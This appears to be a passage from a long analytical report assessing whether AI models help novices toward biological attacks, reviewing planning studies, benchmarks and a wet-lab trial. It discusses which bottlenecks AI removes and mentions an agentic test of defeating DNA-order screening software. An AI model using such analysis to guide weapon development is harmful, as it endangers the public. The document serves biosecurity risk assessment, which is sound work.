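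The sceptics' claims were also hard to check. Two biosecurity researchers told Politico they had seen little or no evidence that current or future models would significantly raise the risk, but they spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation from their funders. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat active on AI, thought most people in the industry who warned of existential threats were sincere, but wondered why so few of them lobbied about biased facial recognition. By Schumer's reasoning, even a warning that can't be checked can influence policy if the harm it describes is severe enough. After a Senate forum in October 2023, he said that some guests were worried about catastrophe and others weren't, but that "when it's that severe, we can't take the risk".

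### Who changed their mind

The clearest concessions came within weeks, in the argument over 1a3orn's essay. A co-author of the policy paper called the criticism of its biological sources valid. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the paper's distinction between current and future models, but denied trying to show that future models would be safe. One self-described supporter of open models thought that "AI isn't useful for making bioweapons" would eventually be a losing argument, because AI was becoming helpful with almost everything. This commenter thought it was better to ask whether AI helped with weapons more than with other work. Another reader suggested asking whether it would help attackers more than defenders.

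One commenter on the critics' side thought it "quite possible" that the government would ban open models more capable than GPT-4 within two years because of biological risk. No such ban came, so this forecast failed too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download for free, lacked the protections built into American ones.

Neither Raji nor Connell appears to have publicly withdrawn her criticism. The position of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, is less clear. In 2023 its executive director, Zach Graves, told Politico that effective altruists put too much weight on very unlikely existential risks, while his colleague Samuel Hammond defended them. In 2026 the foundation helped to organise the AI executives' letter on DNA screening. But supporting screening does not require accepting any particular forecast about AI, and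 its supporters that year included libertarians, progressives and the rival executives who signed the letter.

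## Can AI models now supply the missing knowledge?

The July 2023 forecast's central claim was that models would be able to supply all the missing pieces. Researchers can test much of this claim with planning studies and benchmarks, without a laboratory. When Amodei testified, nobody had published a comparison of people with and without a model. Two appeared in January 2024, both using models from 2023, so they show how far models had to improve for the forecast to come true.

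### The first controlled studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND planning study in which twelve teams of three played attackers and wrote plans. Three teams worked on each of four invented scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model. RAND used two models, which it called A and B. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Most participants were not novices, because RAND tried to give every team a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models.

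Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The biologists judged the biology and the security experts judged the operational side. RAND then multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so that a good score on one side couldn't make up for a very low score on the other. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 would get 2.2 overall, while a plan with two 3s would get 3.

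| Average score | Internet only | Model A | Model B | Both models | p-value, both models against internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 0.37 |
| Operations | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.38 | 0.41 |
| Overall | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 | 3.30 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of these p-values came close. No plan, with or without a model, scored in the range that RAND labelled satisfactory.

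Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help plan a biological attack. This conclusion is stronger than their numbers justify. The study had only twelve teams, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8. They estimated that confirming a difference as small as 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams (about sixteen times, judging by their own figures).

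The models also had their safeguards on, and Model A refused so many detailed questions that its users often went back to Google. Amodei's forecast was about what would happen without adequate safeguards, so a study in which safeguards hindered users is weak evidence about it.

Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. RAND added three teams with different backgrounds. Two of them knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of the fifteen, even though both teams had a model. The third, whose members were very experienced with language models, came first. But its members owed their result mainly to careful reading of scientific papers, and its plan did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. One of the internet-only teams spent the first page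 of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. With only four teams in the comparison group, a few oddities like that can hide any effect of a chatbot.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger but much shorter experiment. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Participants had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and typically took about three hours. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks. One of the company's virologists graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the grades.

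GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. The experts' answers were also more complete by 0.82 points and the students' by 0.41, though this may only mean that people with a chatbot write more down. Neither group finished faster.

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for running many tests. The correction guards against chance results, but it also makes real effects easier to miss. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. It also argued that missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm in this kind of work, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the corrected result. GPT-4 probably helped the experts a little.

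Expertise may not explain why the experts gained more than the students. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent a fair amount of time struggling with its refusals.

OpenAI's staff were also surprised to find that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips were "just a quick internet search away". This supports Raji's complaint about information anyone can Google. It also seems to weaken Amodei's warning about steps that Google doesn't help with, although nobody outside the companies can say whether OpenAI's tasks included those steps.

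### Casagrande's preview of the RAND study

Less than two months before RAND's study came out, Casagrande told the closed Senate forum that teams with a model planned the operational side "significantly better". We can also check this claim against the scores RAND published.

Mouton and colleagues published the operational scores separately, and the scores don't support Casagrande's claim. Teams with a model averaged 3.38 and teams without one averaged 3.06, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Even the most favourable comparison, between Model A and the internet alone, was not significant (p = 0.14). Teams with Model B scored slightly lower than teams without a model.

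Casagrande's claim has some basis in the operations scores, where Model A's teams tied with the internet-only team in one scenario and beat it in the other three. If we compare each of these teams only with the internet-only team that had the same scenario, which favors his claim, the p-value falls to about 0.10. He may have seen early scores, since two of the eight experts worked with his firm and the experts scored the plans individually before discussing them for two days and scoring them again. He may also have included the extra teams, or used "significantly" to mean "noticeably", though he used the same word about the scientific side, where it reads like a statistical result.

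Casagrande called the finding preliminary, but it was the only evidence in his statement that came from comparing people who used a model with people who didn't, and the published results did not support it. Without it, his forecast for 2024 rested on Gryphon's private tests of how often models answered correctly.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

By 2025, the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio runs, offered a much harder public test of what models knew. It covers practical problems in virology laboratories, especially working out why an experiment has gone wrong. Amodei had counted this kind of troubleshooting among the missing pieces, so the test is more relevant to his forecast than a general biology exam would be.

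Each question comes with a list of statements, usually between four and ten, and the test-taker gets credit only for picking out all of the true ones and none of the false ones. A question with four statements has 16 possible answers and one with ten has 1,024, so guessing rarely succeeds. For a human comparison, the test's developers gave expert virologists 15 to 30 minutes per question. The virologists could look up anything but couldn't ask a colleague or a language model.

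According to Zhang and colleagues, in April 2025 the leading model outperformed 94% of the virologists, who were answering questions in their own specialities. This was three months before the forecast's two-to-three-year period began, but 2025 was the first of the years Amodei had named to Hawley.

The result is impressive, but the test format favours the model in some ways. The correct explanation is already on the list, and recognising it is easier than thinking of it. The questions also contain the relevant details, whereas a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter. A virologist in a real laboratory can also ask a colleague or repeat the experiment.

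### Novices with the models of 2025

A score like that doesn't measure what a beginner could do with the model. Zhang and colleagues at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, tested this and published the results in February 2026. They used eight benchmarks, including the virology test, and gave people far longer than OpenAI had, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants with AI could use several models and check them against each other.

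Ten people in the study, from fields such as English and political science, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each typically did one long coding or problem-solving task, with or without models.

Zhang and colleagues' main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. The comparison group got about 5% of answers right, which is odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, close to the researchers' figure of just over 17%. So the success rate rose by roughly 12 percentage points, or a factor of about three and a half. The ends of the interval correspond to success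 rates of about 12% and 27%.

That is a large uplift by either measure, and far clearer than anything in the 2024 studies. But novices using some of the best models of early 2025 still got about five answers in six wrong.

On the virology test, the novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. This partly answers the sceptics of 2023, who asked whether a search engine would have done just as well, since for these ten people it clearly didn't. Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, including the virology test (27.7% to 22.2%) and a test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%). Experts did better on molecular biology, by 32.5% to 25.3%.

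The comparison with experts isn't quite fair, because the experts had at most half an hour for each question and worked without AI. An expert with a model and several hours might have outscored everyone.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as novices using them. On LAB-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology research, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using them scored 42.2%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some of the others may have rejected correct answers.

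The one big exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very difficult academic questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues think this shows the value of people working with models on more open-ended problems. But they also say they stopped collecting data for this benchmark early because a few participants found questions from it posted in full online. Finding those questions could explain some or all of the gap.

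The other exception was a long virology task, on which novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper that the answer depended on, and once people had it, a model didn't seem to add anything. This is limited evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But it fits with OpenAI's finding in 2024 that much of the information is already public. Much of the help models give beginners may be finding the right source and explaining it, which is still useful to someone who wouldn't have found it.

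Amodei's phrase about knowledge "that can't be found on Google or in textbooks" looks too simple, because the ten novices had Google and still got 19 out of 20 virology questions wrong. The answers may well have been in the scientific literature, but they were effectively unavailable to the novices.

### Could the novices tell when they were right?

Recognising wrong answers matters a great deal in a task with many steps, and the results here are less worrying. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for the comparison group. Models therefore made people's confidence a slightly better guide, but someone relying on it to choose between answers would still often be wrong. Most participants with models tried to check what they were told, and about half said they were unsure when different models disagreed.

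The study's figure on safeguards has also attracted attention. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse. In the body of the paper, they make the weaker claim that 89.6% gave *no indication* of difficulty in getting past safeguards. A language model produced this figure by sorting participants' written comments, so someone who never mentioned a refusal would count towards the 89.6% even if they had difficulty. Participants were also answering exam-style questions, which are less likely to set off a safeguard than a request for help with a weapon. Still, the figure suggests that safeguards rarely stopped people from doing these particular tasks.

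The study's main weakness is its size. Ten people answered all the written questions, so the results could look different with another ten. Some participants also had experience testing language models, and all of them knew whether they had been given one. The researchers couldn't rule out that someone in the comparison group secretly used a model, although most people doing the written tasks were hourly staff with nothing to gain from doing so. The effect is so large that these problems are unlikely to account for all of it.

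The paper's timing matters more for the forecast, because it appeared well inside the forecast window but its results mostly reflect models from just before the window opened. Claude Opus 4, one of the newest models, came out in May 2025, halfway through data collection, and only 11% of participants used it.

### The models of 2026

The best public evidence for the window itself comes from SecureBio, which tests some of OpenAI's models before release. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. They scored above the experts on all of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks. The results were strong but less conclusive on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a long piece of work by itself with software tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* recorded the highest scores up to then on three of its four knowledge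 benchmarks.

Two later models came after the two to three years in Amodei's written testimony, but within the wider period he gave Hawley. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of about 61% on the virology test, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra. The expert baseline was 21.6%. The models' scores exclude questions they refused to answer. This is appropriate for testing a forecast about models without guardrails, because the scores measure what a model knows rather than what an ordinary customer could get from it.

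The all-or-nothing marking makes the differences look bigger than they are. If we assume that every question had six statements and that someone's mistakes were independent, we can work out how often they would have to judge a single statement correctly to get each score.

| Test-taker | Questions entirely right | Single statements right, if each question has six |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% | 61% |
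| Expert virologists | 22% | 78% |
| Novices with models from 2025 | 28% | 81% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026 | 61% | 92% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the last column, so novices with the internet did only a little better than chance. The model still made mistakes, but fewer than half as many as the experts.

Comparing the model's score with the experts' is much more informative than either score alone. A score of 61% does not mean a 61% chance of getting each step of a real project right. If it did, a virologist who scores 22% would finish a ten-step project about once in four million attempts. Virologists finish projects regularly because they choose problems they understand, get advice, and try again when something fails.

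GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on SecureBio's newer version of the test, which is meant to prevent models from exploiting clues in the wording of the questions.

But progress has been uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on the pathogen test but worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio didn't think there had been a distinct jump in ability between the two.

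The agentic results are harder to interpret. In one test, the model had to rebuild published AI tools for biology using only the scientific papers about them. A version without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across tasks, and it sometimes beat the published results. Another test measured whether an agent could defeat the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%, and GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.8%. Obtaining materials is partly a problem of knowledge too. But an agent that defeats the software could still fail to get an order filled, because a supplier can also check who the customer is.

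### Where models still fail

One of OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra had a much less alarming result, according to the company's account, which Turner (2026) quotes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version without safeguards. They kept their requests short and open-ended, as someone without specialist knowledge might at an early stage. They judged that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into anything creative or new.

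Two people's opinion of an exercise that nobody else can inspect is limited evidence, and they might have got more from the model by guiding it. This evidence counts against Matheny's warning about weapons worse than anything in nature, but hardly at all against Amodei's, because a person who wants to make a known weapon doesn't need new ideas. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model High for biological and chemical ability, so the company thinks it could help novices with threats that already exist.

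Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found similarly mixed results a year earlier. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the institute reported in December 2025 that leading models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. Plasmids are small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells, and many laboratories design them routinely. The institute also cautioned that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real work.

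The institute's finding is valuable partly because it comes from outside SecureBio, which runs the virology test, helped to run the novice study and carried out these assessments of OpenAI's models. SecureBio's work therefore raises the same worry about shared mistakes as Gryphon's did. The institute used its own benchmark and also found models ahead of experts. Its result on plasmids is probably out of date, because several generations of models have come out since.

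### Models that anyone can download

All of these scores come from closed models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. By December 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones in general ability.

A gap of some months between open and closed models gives little protection. The leading closed model outscored 94% of the virologists in April 2025, so an open model less than about 20 months behind would already have reached that level. This is an inference from general ability, and it could be wrong about biology. For example, a developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data, and the model might then be good at programming but poor at virology. Unless the developers of the best open models have done something like that, knowledge good enough to outscore most specialists in early 2025 is probably now available,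 with no one in a position to refuse requests for it.

The number of people who could benefit depends on this, but Amodei's forecast doesn't, because he told the Senate that he was thinking of the frontier models.

### Which of the missing pieces do these tests cover?

AI models supply laboratory knowledge best, and the forecast looks accurate there. In 2023 models answered "incompletely and unreliably", but they now beat specialists on practical questions about the specialists' own field, including the troubleshooting that Amodei had in mind. The novice study shows that beginners can get much of this knowledge from a model and that most of them can't get it from a search engine.

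No one outside Anthropic can tell whether AI models now supply all the missing steps, because the company never published its list of them. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 39% of virology questions wrong, and those errors may be scattered at random or concentrated on something essential. If they are concentrated, the model could be far better than any virologist on average and still leave a would-be attacker without an essential step.

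These benchmarks also provide little evidence about the rest of an attack. Gryphon's questions in 2023 covered every stage of making and using a weapon, but the public tests since then mostly cover biology and laboratory work. RAND's study is the only one here that scored the operational side of a whole plan, and its models are more than three years old. It would be very useful to repeat the study with several times as many teams and a 2026 model that has no safeguards. If Amodei was right, the participants would write far better plans for a biological attack, so researchers might understandably hesitate.

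Good answers to separate questions also don't show that someone can combine them. A beginner who asks a model about ten steps has to notice when the answer to the seventh contradicts the answer to the third. Zhang and colleagues' participants, who were wrong more than half the time when they felt certain, might not notice. Agents that carry out long tasks by themselves could reduce this problem by combining the answers themselves. An outside group, Sequitur Research, has tested this in a simulation that OpenAI describes in the GPT-6.2 system card. GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and run several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms and recover from its own mistakes. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which an amateur wouldn't have. Turner quotes OpenAI as saying it doesn't yet have a threshold for which results should cause concern.

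Written tests cannot show whether someone given exact instructions can carry them out in a lab. Wet-lab trials measure this directly, and have so far found much smaller benefits from AI than written tests have.

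## Does AI help untrained people succeed in a laboratory?

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the most informative wet-lab trial so far. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The window for Amodei's forecast opened on 25 July, halfway through, so the trial shows how much models could help novices at about the earliest date his written testimony allowed. A large effect would have supported his forecast, but a small one would not have refuted it, because the window had another year to run.

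### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI models. They then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters companies use to catch dangerous requests, so the trial fits the guardrail condition.

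Participants worked alone for up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. These represented stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used safe materials. The study also included a warm-up task in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and an extra task in measuring RNA. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used an AI model.

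| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 of 77 (82%) | 59 of 76 (78%) |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 (69%) | 42 of 76 (55%) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 of 77 (16%) | 14 of 76 (18%) |
| Virus production | 14 of 77 (18%) | 9 of 76 (12%) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 of 77 (10%) | 5 of 76 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |

The last row shows the main measure, which the researchers chose before the trial began. Slightly fewer people finished with models than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.759). The risk ratio, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

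Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left the trial early or missed too many sessions as not finishing. They lowered the standard for virus production after the trial ended, but before they knew which results came from which group. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with an interest in the result. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

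### Why nine finishers can't settle the question

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so luck could easily have changed the result. If 6% of novices can finish whether or not they have a model, a group of 77 would have one to eight finishers about 95% of the time.

The results for the separate tasks show how this could happen. With models, 14 people produced the virus and 12 completed the cloning, but only four did both. Without models, nine produced the virus and 14 completed the cloning, and five did both. If just two more people with models had done both, that group would have had six successes to the other group's five.

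If the true success rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the confidence interval means the rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 17%. So models might have made novices much less likely to succeed, or more than doubled their chances.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of people to finish without models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were lower, so the trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling. If models raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the improvement only 36% of the time. If models raised it to about 17%, the trial would detect it 73% of the time. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

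The trial rules out a very large effect. If models had multiplied the success rate by five, about 25 people using them would have finished, but only four did. The leading models of mid-2025 didn't enable most novices to carry out this work in eight weeks. But a doubling remains possible, and many people would say that doubling the number of capable novices "greatly" widens the range of potential attackers.

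### Signs of a smaller benefit

Models probably helped with cell culture. The success rate was 1.25 times as high with them (p = 0.059), and people succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was slightly larger, with 80% succeeding with models and 63% without (p = 0.025). This second comparison is less reliable than it looks, because having a model may have affected who kept coming. Hong and colleagues also compared the two groups on four tasks. If models had no effect and the tasks were independent, at least one task would have a p-value of 0.059 or lower about 22% of the time.

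People with models also got further through the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and more people completed the step with a model than without one in every case except the end of the cloning task. These 22 results aren't independent, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four. A more careful analysis put the probability that models helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

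The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 86% chance that it helps at all. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The 1.4 figure is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but the researchers decided on this analysis afterwards, and it covers success at one task rather than a whole project.

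An uplift of 1.4 is much smaller than the factor of about three and a half that Zhang and colleagues found on written questions.

### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI models.

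These forecasters were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with models. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer finishers out of 77 would have been about one in a million. But the ratio they expected, 2.25, is within the trial's confidence interval, so they could still have been right about the uplift.

The virologists overestimated novices most, predicting success rates of 30% without models and 40% with them. Superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists therefore expected a 1.3-fold uplift, which is closer to the pooled estimate than the superforecasters' twofold uplift. The virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for beginners while being fairly realistic about how much a chatbot adds.

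Most forecasters made only small changes to their views of the danger. The median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. A small change seems right for a trial that nine people finished. The forecasters also predicted that if someone repeated the trial in 2026, 7% of novices with access to AI models would finish. That is barely higher than in 2025, and it may be too low if the main problem in 2025 was bad advice from the models.

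### How much of the failure was the models' fault?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem. This later analysis by SecureBio and RAND draws on the notebooks and conversations of the 77 participants who had access to models. It concentrates on the cloning task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before doing the physical work.

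Sixty of the 77 people requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, so it looked as though most people knew what to do but couldn't do it by hand. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 of the 56 used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used a method that could have worked.

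Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 requested them but had an unworkable approach, and 17 had a workable approach but still failed. A better model could, in principle, have given at least 31 of them a workable approach in writing. Of the 29 people who had a workable approach, 12 (41%) succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions much better than models from mid-2025 did. Both findings lend some support to Amodei's forecast, since he expected later models to be more reliable.

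But the analysis doesn't measure uplift, because it follows only people who had models. Hong and colleagues found that people with models and people using the internet alone requested the correct materials at similar rates. The internet-only group may have made just as many mistakes in the laboratory. We would need the same count from their notebooks to know whether the models misled people or just failed to help them.

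The 41% could also be too high. People who found a workable approach may have been more careful or more talented than the others, and so more likely to succeed at the physical work too. If they weren't, and a perfect model had given all 60 people a workable approach, about 25 would have completed the cloning, or 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the people who had only the internet. That would be an uplift of about 1.8 for only one of the three core tasks.

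A model that can fix several mistakes may still be unable to plan the whole job. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark of complete cloning plans, GPT-6 Astra scored only 30.6%. It rarely lacked basic knowledge, but it left out checks that an experienced molecular biologist would make, and novices are the least likely to notice these omissions.

Another possible explanation is that participants used the models poorly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, even though that is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. However, the people who used the models most were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and neither were those who uploaded more pictures. Participants with models also lost some confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

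### Smaller and unpublished trials

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with ten employees who had no wet-lab experience. Their task, which took about three days, was to get harmless bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only the internet.

On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with o1 and three without it had finished. If o1 had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favor about 26% of the time on the first attempt and half the time after both. The results are consistent with uplift, as the researchers say, but they are nearly as consistent with no uplift.

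Romero-Severson and colleagues also let an expert help anyone who was stuck. This helped show how people behaved at every stage, but it probably reduced the difference between the groups, since the expert could fill gaps that a model would otherwise have filled. In early tests, people using a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice were often instructed to press a red button on equipment that had none. Using o1 seemed to solve this, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

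The researchers conclude that uplift studies should stop seeking statistical significance and focus on describing what happens. Descriptions are very useful for learning why people fail, as the later work on the cloning task shows. But they don't show legislators how many more people could succeed with AI, which a trial with several hundred participants could estimate.

Britain's AI Security Institute has reported a more worrying result. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as finding in internal studies that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. But some of Active Site's novices succeeded at hard tasks without one, so the result is hard to judge without knowing how many more succeed with a model, and the quotation doesn't include that number.

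In a planning study described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure if they used a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer reported this as "almost five times more likely", which is wrong unless success without a model is rare. If 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% succeeded with a model, or 2.7 times as many. The institute tested some procedures in a real laboratory to check whether the written instructions worked, not whether novices could follow them.

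AISI hopes to release more of its laboratory results. For now, the rest are private evidence, like Anthropic's in 2023, although AISI, unlike Anthropic, does not sell AI models.

Nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial with the models of 2026. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an essay by Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, proposing that researchers run such trials about every six months. Righetti puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark cost, and thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running. When a trial takes a year to prepare and eight weeks to run, the results will almost always be about models that companies have already replaced.

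### Is tacit knowledge a real barrier?

Many people saw the Active Site result as evidence that the need for tacit knowledge protects us. This interpretation fits Romero-Severson and colleagues' view that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge.

Several findings support them. Of the 29 people with a workable approach to cloning, 17 still failed. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because copying a movement is easier than following a description of it. On *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about real laboratory procedures, models did comparatively worse on questions that needed tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would think best.

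The opposing case is that "tacit knowledge" includes some skills that take a few days to learn and others that take years. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. They estimate that learning to follow a whole procedure on time and spot common problems takes weeks to months, while learning to work out the cause of an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier but argue that the simplest kinds of misuse don't require it.

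American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and 7,500 students a year take part in an international competition to engineer living things. This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills. But those students had teachers and teammates to ask when an experiment failed, and an attacker working in secret might have no one to ask.

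The Active Site trial tested people working alone, with mixed results. Cell culture seemed to need the most tacit knowledge, and Hong and colleagues had expected it to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. Yet 55% of novices managed it with only the internet. Far fewer managed cloning, which depended much more on choosing the right materials and method, and so on knowledge that can be written down. These results support Jia and colleagues. However, only about 6% of participants completed all three core tasks, even though they had a well-equipped laboratory, free materials and a simplified version of the work.

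If Jia and colleagues are right that basic skills are easy to learn, the overall danger is higher, but AI doesn't necessarily add much to it. Someone who can learn to handle cells from videos doesn't need a chatbot for that. Their argument supports Amodei's forecast mainly when combined with the analysis of the cloning task. If hands-on skills are easy to learn and people mostly fail because they choose the wrong approach, then improved written advice could make a large difference. But SecureBio staff worked on both pieces, so they are not independent.

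The trial's artificial conditions don't clearly favour either side. Real attackers would have to find their own laboratory and materials and join the separate tasks into one project, so fewer would succeed. But they might also have more than eight weeks, stronger motivation and the freedom to study at home, which the trial prohibited. These differences could also raise or lower the uplift from AI. For example, a model might be especially useful for setting up a laboratory, which Hong and colleagues didn't test.

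### Do trained people matter more?

Some critics of the trial think it studied the wrong people. People with biology training can make better use of a model's answers, so improving models should help them before helping novices. On this view, waiting for a trial to show that novices can succeed would mean recognizing the danger too late.

The US Justice Department blamed the deadly letter attacks of 2001 on a government biodefence researcher. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also had members with graduate degrees in science, but its biological attacks failed, which suggests that even trained people can lack knowledge that a model might supply.

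The best argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose that one person in a million would carry out a biological attack if able to. A country with 300 million untrained people and 200,000 trained biologists would have about 300 dangerous novices, but only a one in five chance of having at least one dangerous biologist. A biologist would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same danger.

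That could easily be true if novices almost always fail. The comparison also depends on how much AI changes each group's chances. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from zero to one in 10,000, the expected number of successful attacks among 300 dangerous novices would rise by 0.03. If it raised a biologist's chance from 10% to 20%, the expected number among biologists would rise by 0.02. These figures are invented, but they show that a benefit to novices far too small for any trial to detect could matter as much as a doubling of experts' chances.

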